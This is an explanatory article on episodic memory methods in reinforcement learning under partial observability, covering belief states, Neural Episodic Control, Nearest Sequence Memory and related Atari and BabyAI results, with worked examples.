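# Differentiable episodic memory for planning under partial observability

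## Acting on incomplete information and storing past experience

Differentiable episodic memory is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In these methods, the agent stores records of particular past experiences separately from the weights of its neural network. When a similar situation comes up, it finds the relevant records and uses them to decide what to do. "Differentiable" means that the training procedure can use calculus to trace an error in the result back through the lookup and adjust the parts that produced it.

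Researchers began giving agents stores of past experience largely because neural networks learn slowly. Ramani (2019), in *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning*, notes that systems learning arcade games needed millions of interactions, or hundreds of hours of play, to match a human player. A store can hold a useful experience after it has happened once. But the agent has to recognise when that experience applies, which is hard when it sees only part of its surroundings, because two situations that look the same may require opposite actions.

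### Partial observability and belief states

The usual model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action, so an agent that can see the state does not need to remember its past.

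*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) covers the case in which the agent cannot see the state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). S, A, T and R are as before. Ω is the set of observations the agent can receive, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of receiving observation o when action a leads to state s′.

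Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares in a row, with the goal at square 3. Squares 1, 2 and 4 are aliased, meaning that they are different states that produce the same observation. The agent can try to move east or west, but one time in ten it moves the opposite way, and at a wall it stays where it is. An agent that uses a fixed rule to choose an action from its latest observation must do the same thing on all three aliased squares, although the goal lies east of squares 1 and 2 and west of square 4. Choosing at random does somewhat better, because a fixed rule tends to trap the agent in a loop. To act well, the agent needs to remember what it has done and seen.

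One way of remembering is to keep a belief state b, a probability distribution over the hidden states. After action a and observation o, the new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability of reaching each state after the action, the factor O lowers the probability of states in which the observation would be unlikely, and the denominator rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

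Suppose the agent starts with a belief of one third in each blank square. It tries to go east and sees another blank square, so its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It tries east again, sees a blank square again, and the belief becomes 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is probably against the eastern wall. A move west would now reach the goal with probability 0.68, and a third move east with probability 0.22. If the agent had instead started by going west and seen a blank square, its belief would be 0.90, 0.05, 0 and 0.05, and it should head east. The agent sees a blank square in both cases, and only its history differs, meaning the sequence of observations, actions and rewards up to the present step.

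The belief state is a sufficient statistic of the history, so once the agent has computed it correctly, no other information about the past would improve its decisions. Knowing only the most probable state is not enough, because the agent must also track its uncertainty to work out when to seek information. If it is badly lost, for example, its best action may be to read a sign or look for a landmark.

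Computing a belief in this way requires T and O, and most learning agents start with neither. Deep reinforcement learning generally uses a recurrent network instead, which carries a vector of numbers (the hidden state) from one step to the next and learns what to keep in it. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested several such networks on a grid with an invisible path. A wrong step sends the agent back but leaves the path unchanged, so the agent has to remember which steps failed. With an added reward for exploring, their best network succeeded in 63% of evaluation runs, while an agent without memory succeeded in none. Two older recurrent designs reached only 17% and 18% with the same added reward, so having a memory does not guarantee that a network keeps the right things in it.

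### Returns, Q-values and the cost of planning

Agents compare courses of action by their return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It can also be read as the probability that the run continues after each step, since the discounted sum of rewards equals the expected total reward of a run that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy (a rule for choosing actions).

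Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 must choose between two actions. The first gives a reward of 5 immediately and ends the run. The second gives nothing for two steps and then, with probability 0.8, a reward of 10. The second action's Q-value is 0.8 × 0.9² × 10 = 6.48, so it is the better choice. With γ = 0.5, its Q-value is 0.8 × 0.5² × 10 = 2, so the agent should choose the first action.

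An agent can estimate a Q-value by waiting until the run ends and adding up the rewards it received. It can also bootstrap, adding the next reward to its discounted estimate of the next state's value. Bootstrapping gives an estimate sooner, but the basic version carries a reward's effect back only one step at a time. Under partial observability, both methods can give wrong estimates if the agent stores them by current observation. The estimate for "go east on a blank square" mixes what happened on square 1 with what happened on square 4, and may be right for neither. The agent has to store Q-values by belief or history instead.

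Planning means working out the consequences of several future steps before acting, so a Q-value is not a plan, however the agent obtained it. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) define planning in terms of using a model, meaning the ability to try out actions repeatedly from the same state. People can do this in their heads but not in the world.

In a POMDP, a plan must also branch on what the agent will see. Kaelbling and colleagues write such a plan as a tree, with an action at the top and a branch below it for every possible observation, each leading to the next action. With two actions and two observations, as in the corridor, a five-step tree has 31 decision points, so there are 2³¹ (about two billion) such trees. Planning algorithms can usually discard most of them, because some other tree does at least as well whatever the agent believes.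 The remaining computation still grows quickly, which motivates acting on recalled episodes.

### Acting on recalled episodes

Episodic control came from neuroscience. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan asked why an animal should ever act on its memory of a single event when it could use statistics gathered from many. Earlier work had described two systems for choosing actions, one that searches forward through a model of the environment and one that relies on habit, using action values learned slowly by bootstrapping. Lengyel and Dayan proposed episodic control as a third and linked it to the hippocampus, a brain structure that memory for events depends on. Whenever a reward is larger than expected, the controller stores the exact sequence of states and actions that led to it. When it reaches any of those states again, it repeats the sequence. If it has stored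 several sequences for the same state, it follows the one that led to the largest reward.

They tested this in simulation by comparing episodic control with a model-based controller on small decision trees with four actions at each choice point. They added noise to the model-based controller to represent the errors a brain with limited working memory would make in searching a tree. Episodic control did better when experience was scarce, because after a few trials all actions look about equally good and a small evaluation error can put them in the wrong order. Its lead lasted longer in trees with more branches. With more experience, the model-based controller overtook the episodic controller, which hardly improved.

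How long the lead lasts depends on the amount of noise, which Lengyel and Dayan acknowledge setting by hand. More important for partial observability, the simulated subject always knew which state it was in. Repeating what worked in a state is sound only if the agent can distinguish that state from others that look the same, and the simulations did not test this.

Later simulations fit the broad pattern. *Why might animals remember?*, a review in comparative psychology, describes a comparison by Zeng and colleagues in which episodic control learned fastest but explored less and tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. Agents that used their stored experience for offline training did better in the long run. According to the review, evidence that people and animals learn this way is harder to find.

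Gershman and Daw (2017) gave Lengyel and Dayan's (2007) idea a statistical form. When someone has met an option only once or twice, a running average is little help, but they can still estimate the option's value from individual remembered episodes, giving more weight to those that resemble the present case. Iyer (2025), in *One shot reinforcement learning decisions engage hippocampus*, builds on this argument and notes that few experiments on people combine gradual learning and episodic memory from trial to trial.

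Lengyel and Dayan thought similarity-weighted recall was psychologically implausible, since people find it very hard to recall many closely related episodes at once, let alone without bias. They also doubted that the result would still be episodic memory, because an average over many episodes is a statistical summary. The first objection does not apply to a computer, which can compare the present situation with every stored record.

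### Keys, entries and lookup

An episodic store in a computer is a list of entries, each with a key and contents. The contents may be a value estimate, a description of what the agent saw, or a whole stretch of experience. The key is a vector, usually computed from the agent's situation by a neural network called the encoder. To search the store, the agent computes a key for the present moment, measures its distance from the stored keys, and returns or combines the contents of the closest entries. When it combines them, a function called a kernel turns each distance into a weight, so that closer entries count more.

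The encoder can also create aliasing. Two rooms may look different to the agent's camera but receive nearly the same key if the encoder drops the detail that distinguishes them. Model-Free Episodic Control, an early system, shrinks each observation with a fixed random matrix, so experience can't change what the matrix discards. As Ramani explains, this system also stores the highest return received for each state and action rather than the average. This is reasonable in a nearly deterministic game, but where chance or a hidden state determines the outcome, one lucky run leaves an inflated value in the store.

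Differentiability makes it possible to train the encoder. If a lookup returns the contents of the closest entry, a small change in the key usually leaves the output unchanged and occasionally makes it jump to a different entry. The slope is zero or undefined, so it can't be used to work out how the encoder should change. With a kernel-weighted average, a small change in the key slightly changes the weights, and therefore the output. The training procedure can then compute how the final error depends on each parameter in the encoder, and over many corrections the keys come to reflect what matters for the outcome. Ramani describes Neural Episodic Control, which looks up the value of each action in this way, as the first system with a memory to be differentiable from end to end. However, it averages over a limited number of nearest entries. The set of selected entries still changes abruptly,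 and the correction accounts only for the entries in that set.

### Two meanings of "episodic"

In psychology an episodic memory is a memory of a particular event, while in reinforcement learning an episode is one run of the task. Researchers therefore use "episodic" both for stores that keep their entries across many runs and for stores that are erased after each run. Le, George and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls*, reserve the term for stores that persist throughout training, and compare the other kind to working memory. Malegaonkar and colleagues call an exploration reward "episodic" because it resets with every run, and use "memory" only for the hidden state of a recurrent network.

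A store that lasts for one run can hold what the agent saw three rooms ago, which helps it work out where it is now. A persistent store holds the outcomes of similar situations in earlier runs, which helps the agent estimate the value of an action. If the keys of a persistent store reflect only the current observation, the store does not resolve aliasing and may preserve an estimate that conflates different states for a long time.

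### Three questions for every system

Episodic memory systems differ mainly in what serves as the key, what an entry holds, and how the retrieved material enters the plan. In the agent built by Le and colleagues, the key is a vector in which a recurrent network summarises the whole run so far. Two identical-looking squares can therefore receive different keys, provided that the network retains the difference in what came before. To encourage this, Le and colleagues train the network to reconstruct earlier steps of the run from noisy cues. Each entry holds a single number, an estimate of the return that followed.

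To choose an action, the agent uses the same network to predict what the summary would become after each candidate action. It then looks up the value stored near that predicted summary, discounts it, and adds the immediate reward it expects. The agent plans only one step ahead and relies on the stored values for everything after that. Le and colleagues report faster learning than competing agents, including on tasks where the current observation is not enough. A drawback of the richer key is that whole histories seldom repeat exactly. The agent therefore hardly ever finds a perfect match, and each new result has to adjust the values of neighbouring entries as well as its own.

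## Neural Episodic Control: looking up the value of an action

The controller that Lengyel and Dayan simulated always had access to its current state. An agent playing a video game receives only pixels, so it needs a rule for deciding when two screens are similar enough for the outcome of one to help predict the outcome of the other. Model-Free Episodic Control uses a fixed rule, while Neural Episodic Control, published a year later by many of the same researchers at Google DeepMind, learns the rule from rewards.

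### Model-Free Episodic Control

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, built an agent that keeps a table of the highest return it has ever obtained from each action in each state. The agent treats each grey-scale screen of 84 by 84 pixels as a list of 7,056 numbers and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix to get a key of 64 numbers. This random projection roughly preserves distances, so screens with similar pixels get similar keys. In a second version, the keys came from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Blundell and colleagues trained it on a million frames of random play before the agent started learning.

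At each step the agent searches a separate table for each action. If it finds the exact key, it uses the stored return. Otherwise it takes the plain average of the returns stored under the nearest keys, 11 of them in the Atari games. It then chooses the action with the highest result, apart from one step in 200 on which it acts at random. When the run ends, the agent works backwards through it and updates the table:

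Q(s, a) ← max{Q(s, a), R}

Here R is the return that followed action a in state s. If the pair is new, the agent simply stores R.

Blundell and colleagues acknowledge the risk that one lucky run permanently inflates a stored value. Suppose one action always returns 5, while another returns 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. After 20 tries of the second action, there is an 88% chance that the table holds 10 for it, and from then on the agent prefers it. Blundell and colleagues also tried storing each return as it came, rather than keeping the maximum, but this did worse in preliminary experiments.

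The Atari games in the tests were deterministic and began from one of only thirty positions, so the agent often returned to exactly the same state. Its lookups found an exact match about 60% of the time in Q\*bert, 50% in Ms. Pac-Man and 10% in Frostbite. In all five games tested, it learned faster at first than the agents that relied on neural networks alone. In Q\*bert and River Raid, some of those agents later overtook it.

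Blundell and colleagues also tested the method in Labyrinth, a three-dimensional maze, to see whether it depended on exact repetition. Fewer than 0.1% of lookups there found an exact match. On a level where the agent had to collect apples and avoid lemons, the method took fewer than 3 million frames to reach a performance that A3C, a network-based agent, needed more than 40 million steps to match. In Labyrinth, averaging over more neighbours raised the score considerably, and the autoencoder's keys worked better than random projections. The method can therefore generalise to screens it has never seen, at least where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

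### The differentiable neural dictionary

A random projection does not account for which pixels matter. A missile a few pixels wide may determine whether a move is fatal but barely change the distance between two screens, while a scrolling background changes it a lot. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) replaced the projection with a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, and trained it on the rewards the agent received. The network's design comes from the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a 2015 agent whose network outputs the Q-value of every action directly.

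In Neural Episodic Control, the network outputs a key h instead. The agent has one store for each action, which Pritzel and colleagues call a differentiable neural dictionary. A dictionary holds up to 500,000 entries, each consisting of a key hᵢ and a value estimate vᵢ. To estimate the value of an action, the agent computes a weighted sum over that action's dictionary:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = k(h, hᵢ) / Σⱼ k(h, hⱼ)

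The kernel k is the inverse of the squared distance between the keys, with a small constant added:

k(h, hᵢ) = 1 / (‖h − hᵢ‖² + 0.001)

The sum covers only the 50 nearest entries, which the agent finds with an approximate search to avoid comparing the new key with every stored one. The agent repeats the lookup for each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally moves at random.

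The calculation is easier to follow with three neighbours than with fifty:

| Squared distance | Kernel | Weight | Stored value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.90 | 0.739 | 10 | 7.392 |
| 0.4 | 2.49 | 0.186 | 4 | 0.745 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions sum to an estimate of about 8.14. A plain average of the same three values, as in Model-Free Episodic Control, would be 4.67. The last column also gives each entry's share of the estimate, which is useful to an auditor.

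The constant 0.001 prevents division by zero when two keys coincide. An exact match has a kernel value of 1,000, so it almost determines the result by itself. When every neighbour is far away, this kernel spreads the weight more evenly than the common alternative, a Gaussian kernel exp(−d²), where d is the distance. If the squared distances are 10, 12 and 15, the weights are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, whereas the Gaussian would give the nearest entry a weight of 0.88. Pritzel and colleagues wanted to avoid basing the estimate on a single distant memory, and found that their kernel needed less tuning. Memento, a much later memory system for language-model agents, uses the same kind of kernel.

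### Two speeds of learning

The agent writes new entries as it plays. The value it stores combines the rewards it actually received over the next N steps with an estimate of what follows:

Q⁽ᴺ⁾(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γᴺ maxₐ′ Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a′), where n = N

Pritzel and colleagues set N to 100 and the discount factor γ to 0.99. Since the agent acts about 15 times per second of play, the received rewards cover almost seven seconds. For the last term, the agent looks up every action in the state reached at the end of that time and takes the highest estimate. This estimate is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it can still make up a large part of the stored value. An error in one region of the memory can therefore spread to entries written elsewhere. Model-Free Episodic Control avoids this by storing only complete returns, but Pritzel and colleagues found that combining rewards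 with an estimate worked better.

If the exact key is already in the dictionary, the agent moves its value towards the new estimate:

vᵢ ← vᵢ + α(Q⁽ᴺ⁾ − vᵢ)

If the learning rate α is 0.5, a new estimate of 6 changes a stored value of 10 to 8. The rule in Model-Free Episodic Control would leave it at 10. If the key is new, the agent adds an entry. Pritzel and colleagues report that α can be high, so a single experience can change what the agent does the next time it reaches that situation.

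The encoder learns more slowly. The agent keeps a separate buffer of the last 100,000 screens, with the actions taken and their N-step estimates. Every 16 frames, it draws 32 of these at random and predicts their values from the dictionaries. It then uses the squared error between the predictions and the estimates to adjust the encoder, as well as the keys and values used in the lookups.

Suppose the N-step estimate in the worked example was 6, so the prediction of 8.14 was too high. The correction lowers the values of the entries in proportion to their weights, so the nearest one falls most. It also moves the new key away from the entry with value 10 and towards the entries with values 4 and 0.

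Every weight in an ordinary network affects its output in many situations, so a large correction for one situation can undo what the network has learned about others. Engineers therefore use small corrections, which make learning slow. Changing the value of a single entry affects only situations with nearby keys, so the agent can safely use a much higher learning rate for these values than for the network's weights.

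When a dictionary is full, a new entry overwrites the one that has gone longest without appearing among the neighbours in a lookup. This keeps the entries that the agent uses, but it may delete a record of a rare event before the agent meets a similar situation again. The rule ignores the stored value, so it doesn't protect valuable memories that haven't come up recently.

### Results on 57 Atari games

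Pritzel and colleagues tested the agent on 57 Atari games after tuning its settings on six of them. They reported human-normalised scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The table gives the median across the games. Prioritised replay is a version of DQN that trains more often on experiences it predicted badly.

| Frames of play | DQN | Prioritised replay | Model-Free Episodic Control | Neural Episodic Control |
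|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 million | 2.4% | 2.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 10 million | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 20 million | 26.8% | 38.6% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 40 million | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

After a million frames, or less than five hours of play, DQN was still no better than random, while Neural Episodic Control had already learned something useful in many games. By 40 million frames, or 185 hours, prioritised replay had overtaken it. On the mean score, which a few games with very high scores can dominate, three of the comparison agents were already ahead of it at 20 million frames.

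Part of Neural Episodic Control's early lead came from using unclipped rewards rather than from its memory. DQN and similar agents clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. In Ms. Pac-Man, this makes eating an enemy worth no more than eating a dot, so the agents have little reason to go after enemies. Neural Episodic Control does not need clipping and learns to pursue the larger rewards. However, it also learned much faster in Pong and Boxing, where clipping makes no difference.

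The comparison with Model-Free Episodic Control does not isolate the benefit of a trained encoder either, because the two agents also differ in their kernels, their discount factors and the values they store. *Random Projection in Neural Episodic Control* (Nishio and Yamane, 2019) replaced the layer that produces the final key with a fixed random projection, while the convolutional layers before it continued to learn. Over 10 million frames, the modified agent scored higher in four of five games. Training the whole encoder is therefore not always an advantage, at least early on, when there is little experience to learn from.

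These results are from 2017, and the agents compared date from 2015 and 2016. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018) reported in *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* a median of 92.8% at 40 million frames on the same 57 games, against 83.3% for Neural Episodic Control. They compared the two methods only at 40 million frames, so the result doesn't show which learns faster in the first few million frames, where Neural Episodic Control had its largest lead.

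### Generalising beyond the stored cases

Lin and colleagues attribute Neural Episodic Control's decline relative to other agents later in training to its table. A network can learn a pattern and apply it to screens unlike any it has seen, whereas a table lookup can only combine values from nearby entries. Nishio and Yamane instead blame the table's limited size, because as play goes on the agent needs more entries than the table can hold to estimate values well. Both problems could contribute. Lin and colleagues also say that the agent's ability to learn declines with longer training, but its median score was still rising between 20 and 40 million frames, although prioritised replay improved faster.

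Their solution, Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks, uses the memory only for training. An ordinary DQN chooses the actions. Alongside it, a table records the highest return obtained from each state and action, as in Model-Free Episodic Control. The network learns by minimising

(Q − S)² + λ(Q − H)²

where Q is its estimate, S is the usual bootstrapped target, and H is the best return on record. Lin and colleagues set λ to 0.1 after trying several values on five games. If S is 7 and H is 10, the loss is smallest when Q is about 7.3. The memory thus pulls the estimate towards the best known outcome without replacing the bootstrapped target. If the table has no exact match for a state, the agent leaves out the second term.

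A reward at the end of a run reaches the network sooner this way, because H already includes all the rewards that followed the action. The network can still generalise to new screens, and the agent no longer has to search for neighbours before each move. But without that search, nobody can trace a particular decision to particular entries.

The mean score rose much more than the median, from 144.8% for Neural Episodic Control to 528.4%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to extremely high scores in games where the same states keep recurring, such as Video Pinball and Atlantis. Atlantis was also one of the five games on which they tuned λ. The median is therefore the better guide to performance on a typical game, and it rose by less than ten percentage points.

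*Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines the two approaches in another way, by training a network to predict the best returns in the table and using that network as the memory. *Model-Free Episodic Control with Online State Aggregation* (Pinto, 2020) keeps the table but makes it smaller by merging new entries into old ones when both their keys and their values are close. Requiring the values to be close guards against aliasing. Merging only very similar entries caused no significant loss in average score across six games, but any merging lowered the peak scores in Q\*bert and Space Invaders, where small details matter. The computation needed to search a large memory remains a concern, and *Learning From Failures* (2026), a paper on robot control, calls efficient retrieval a key bottleneck for episodic control.

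### Settings where outcomes vary

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from games without randomness. Pinto notes that work on episodic control had by default used Atari games with no added randomness. Neural Episodic Control is less vulnerable to randomness than its predecessor because its stored values can fall as well as rise, but Pritzel and colleagues did not test it on tasks where the same action can have different results.

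Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks go back to storing the maximum return. Lin and colleagues point out that the agent acts on its network's estimates, which also reflect average outcomes through the bootstrapped target. But they describe the method as intended for near-deterministic environments and leave tests in random ones to future work.

*Efficient Episodic Memory Utilization of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Na, Seo and Moon, 2024) deals with lucky outcomes more directly. Its method trains teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II and in simulated football. For each remembered state, it counts the team's visits and how many of them led to success. It then gives an extra reward for reaching that state, scaled by the success rate. A state that led to victory once in twenty visits earns only a twentieth of the full bonus, even though its best recorded return is the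 same as that of a state that always led to victory.

Aliasing can make outcomes appear to vary even in a deterministic game. Neural Episodic Control is vulnerable to this because its key reflects only the last few frames. Pritzel and colleagues acknowledge that memories that last for one run suit partially observable tasks, and say that theirs solves a different problem. Na and colleagues largely avoid aliasing by indexing their memory by the full state of the game, which is available during training but hidden from the individual agents when they play.

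### Stale keys

Training the encoder makes stored keys out of date, which does not happen with a fixed projection. As the encoder changes, the same screen produces a different key, but the old key stays in the dictionary. The agent may then fail to find a relevant memory, or retrieve an irrelevant one whose old key happens to be nearby. It also stops finding exact matches, so it adds a second entry for the same situation instead of updating the existing value.

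The problem also occurs in other systems with learned keys. *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (2019) mentions it for an agent that erases its store after every run. *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (2019) describes how it biases new keys to lie closer to recently stored keys than to older ones. A lookup can then return a recent experience instead of a more relevant old one.

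Neural Episodic Control partly corrects for this. The slow update adjusts stored keys along with the encoder, but only those among the 50 neighbours in a training lookup. An entry whose key has drifted too far to be retrieved is not corrected, and the eviction rule eventually removes it. This clears out many stale entries, but the agent loses the experience stored in them. Pritzel and colleagues say that keys remain relatively stable because the encoder changes slowly, but they do not measure the drift.

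One remedy is to freeze the encoder, the network that produces the keys. The language-learning system does this with a pretrained language network, but its keys then cannot adapt to the task. Na and colleagues instead store the original state next to each key and recompute the keys whenever the encoder changes. This keeps the memory consistent but requires more storage and repeated computation. They train their encoder to predict the best return from a state and to reconstruct the state itself, so that states with similar prospects get similar keys. They argue that with a random projection instead, the memory in practice recalls only identical states.

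### Agentic Episodic Control

Every lookup so far has relied on two assumptions, that the current screen is a good guide to what is relevant and that the memory is worth consulting at every step. The second can also fail. *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* (2025) describes maze experiments in which agents with an episodic memory did better once they had relevant experience, but agents without one did better while exploring a new maze. A weighted average returns a number even if none of the entries apply, and the paper suggests that an agent with no relevant memories may give weight to irrelevant ones.

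In *Agentic Episodic Control*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a language model to address both problems. They tested their agent in BabyAI-Text, a set of grid-world tasks that give the agent a written instruction, such as to pick up a grey box, and a written description of the area in front of it. The language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rewrites the instruction and description as a short summary of the direction of the current target, whether the agent is carrying anything, and whether obstacles are immediately ahead or to either side. A fixed text encoder turns this summary into a key. Each memory entry holds a key, the action that led to the highest return from that situation, and that return.

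The agent uses a second prompt to decide whether to consult the memory. Yang and colleagues define a critical state as one in which the best and worst actions have very different Q-values. Computing this would require a trained value network, so they instead ask the language model a much simpler question, whether the summary contains a direction to a target. If the model answers yes, the agent finds the single nearest entry and performs its stored action. Otherwise, the language model chooses an action using a graph of the rooms and doors the agent has found.

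Like Model-Free Episodic Control, this approach uses a fixed encoder, stores the highest return, and has a lookup that is not differentiable. The keys can't go stale, but the agent may again overvalue a lucky result. The language model adds knowledge, acquired before the agent starts playing, of which parts of a description matter.

The GLAM agent is a language model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to choose actions. EM-DRRN adds a memory modelled on Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks to a standard agent for text games. After 70,000 frames, their average success rates over three training runs were as follows.

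| Task | EM-DRRN | GLAM | Agentic Episodic Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Pick up an object among distractors | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Find the key and unlock a door | unsolved | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Find an object across six rooms | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Agentic Episodic Control's clearest result is on the unlocking task, which no other agent in the comparison learned. GLAM did better at going to an object, and the difference on the first pick-up task is small compared with the variation between runs. But Agentic Episodic Control generally learned faster. On that pick-up task, it reached a 40% success rate in 10,000 frames, while GLAM needed 60,000. The comparison did not include Neural Episodic Control itself.

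When Yang and colleagues built keys from the original descriptions instead of the summaries, success at going to an object fell from 0.83 to 0.49. Among 300 states whose best actions they knew, over 95% of nearest neighbours under the summary keys shared the same best action. The memory matters too, since ReAct and Tree of Thoughts, which prompt the same language model to reason before acting, had success rates of only 0.35 and 0.36 at going to an object. On the six-room task, though, they reached 0.19 and 0.20, so the full system's 0.23 is only a slight improvement.

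Yang and colleagues tested selective retrieval by comparing the agent with a version that consulted the same memory at every step. That version did worse on all three tasks, especially unlocking a door. This supports their view that irrelevant memories can interfere with good decisions. It does not show how much of the gain comes from skipping retrieval, because when the full agent skips it, the agent also benefits from the language model's own choice of action.

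The agent also coped well with objects that had not appeared in training. Its success rate stayed at 0.95 on the unlocking task and changed by no more than 0.07 on the others. The prompt's design explains at least some of this. The summary replaces the name of the object the agent is looking for with "target", so a new kind of object can produce the same key as a familiar one. It also leaves out most distances. These choices deliberately give the same key to situations that call for the same action, which helps as long as the prompt's writer has correctly judged which details are irrelevant.

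Calling a language model at each step also takes time, and Yang and colleagues note that this may rule out tasks requiring fast reactions. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters did nearly as well on two of three tasks, but its success rate in the six-room task dropped from 0.23 to 0.13.

The more important limitation under partial observability is that the key still describes only what the agent currently sees and carries, so it does not resolve aliasing. The graph of rooms preserves some of the agent's history, but the agent uses the graph only on steps when it does not consult its episodic memory.

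## Nearest Sequence Memory: matching histories when places look alike

A key based only on the current view can reduce the agent's reward. For example, suppose a maze has two junctions that look identical, and the agent reaches each equally often. Turning left gives a reward of +10 at the first junction and −10 at the second. Turning right gives a reward of 1 at both.

The two junctions produce the same key, so a lookup that averages past results gives left a value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. Right has a value of 1, so the agent always turns right and earns 1. More experience makes the estimate of 0 more precise but doesn't help the agent choose better. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because every left turn is worth 0 on average. Model-Free Episodic Control would do even worse, because its highest recorded return for left is 10, so it would always turn left and earn an average of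 0.

Suppose the agent passes a light on the way, which is red before the first junction and blue before the second. With a key that keeps the colour, the agent can turn left after red for 10 and right after blue for 1, an average of 5.5. If the light shows the right colour only nine times in ten, a left turn after red is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and the average falls to 4.5. Remembering the colour helps as long as the light is right more than 55% of the time.

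The simplest way to keep the colour is to include the last few steps in the key, but someone has to decide how many, and too short a window misses the light. If the window is too long, the agent rarely sees the same key twice, because with ten possible observations and four actions, each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories by 40. The right length can also change from one step of a task to the next.

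### How Nearest Sequence Memory works

McCallum's *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* (1995) introduced Nearest Sequence Memory, a method that adjusts the history length to the situation. The agent records each step's action, observation and reward in one long chain. Each record also holds q, the estimated return from that step's action.

To evaluate an action, the agent finds the past moments at which it took that action. From each one it counts backwards through the chain, checking how many steps in a row match its own most recent steps. A step matches only if the action, observation and reward are all the same, and the count stops at the first mismatch. Written as a formula, the match length between moments i and j is

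n(i, j) = 1 + n(i − 1, j − 1) if the steps just before i and j match, and 0 otherwise.

The action's Q-value is the average q value of the k moments with the longest matches. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves.

Suppose the agent has just passed a red light, walked two steps along a corridor and reached a junction. It has turned left at a junction like this four times before, and what came before the light was different each time.

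| Light on that visit | Matching steps | Stored value of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 10 |
| Red | 4 | 10 |
| Blue | 3 | −10 |
| Blue | 3 | −10 |

With k = 2, the agent averages only the two red visits, so left gets a value of 10 and the agent correctly turns left. With k = 4, it averages all four visits, the value of left falls to 0, and the agent turns right. The longer matches identify the relevant experiences, but they help only if k is small enough to exclude the others.

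After acting, the agent updates every record that voted for the chosen action:

q ← (1 − β)q + β(r + γU)

Here r is the reward stored in the record, U is the highest Q-value in the new situation, and β is the learning rate. In the maze experiments, β and the discount factor γ were both 0.9. If a record has q = 4 and r = 0, and U = 10, then q rises to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.5. The chain held at most 1,000 records in these experiments, and the agent discarded the oldest to make room.

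McCallum's main argument for keeping raw records is that the agent does not know at first which situations it will need to distinguish. If it immediately averages each result into a table of states and later finds that one "state" was really two, it cannot separate the results again. With raw records, it can compare the same experiences in a new way.

### Results, noise and distant cues

McCallum compared Nearest Sequence Memory with three earlier methods, on tasks their designers had used to demonstrate them. In four mazes, the agent saw only whether there was a barrier immediately to its north, east, south and west, so many squares looked the same. Nearest Sequence Memory learned two of the mazes in about a twentieth of the time that Utile Distinction Memory needed, and learned the other two, which the older method had not solved. When a robot had to retrieve two cups, Nearest Sequence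 Memory performed well after about 15 trials, while a recurrent network took about 100.

The third task was to dock a spaceship when some sensors gave wrong readings 30% of the time and some actions failed 70% of the time. Nearest Sequence Memory learned a good policy in under 1,000 steps, compared with almost 8,000 for the Perceptual Distinctions Approach, but its policy was not quite optimal.

McCallum attributes such shortfalls mainly to the method's inability to separate noise from structure. The nearest sequences may have very different values by chance, in which case the agent should average many of them, or because they come from different hidden states, in which case it should use only the closest. The method uses the same k either way. *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (McCallum, 1995) addresses this with Utile Suffix Memory, which arranges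 histories in a tree and uses statistical tests to decide which distinctions to keep.

Exact matching also makes distant cues hard to use. If the agent misreads one corridor square after the light, the count stops there, and the red and blue visits tie. If each step has a 10% chance of failing to match the corresponding step of an otherwise identical run, the count has a 35% chance of reaching a light ten steps back and a 12% chance of reaching one twenty steps back. An extra step in the corridor causes a similar problem because it misaligns all the earlier steps.

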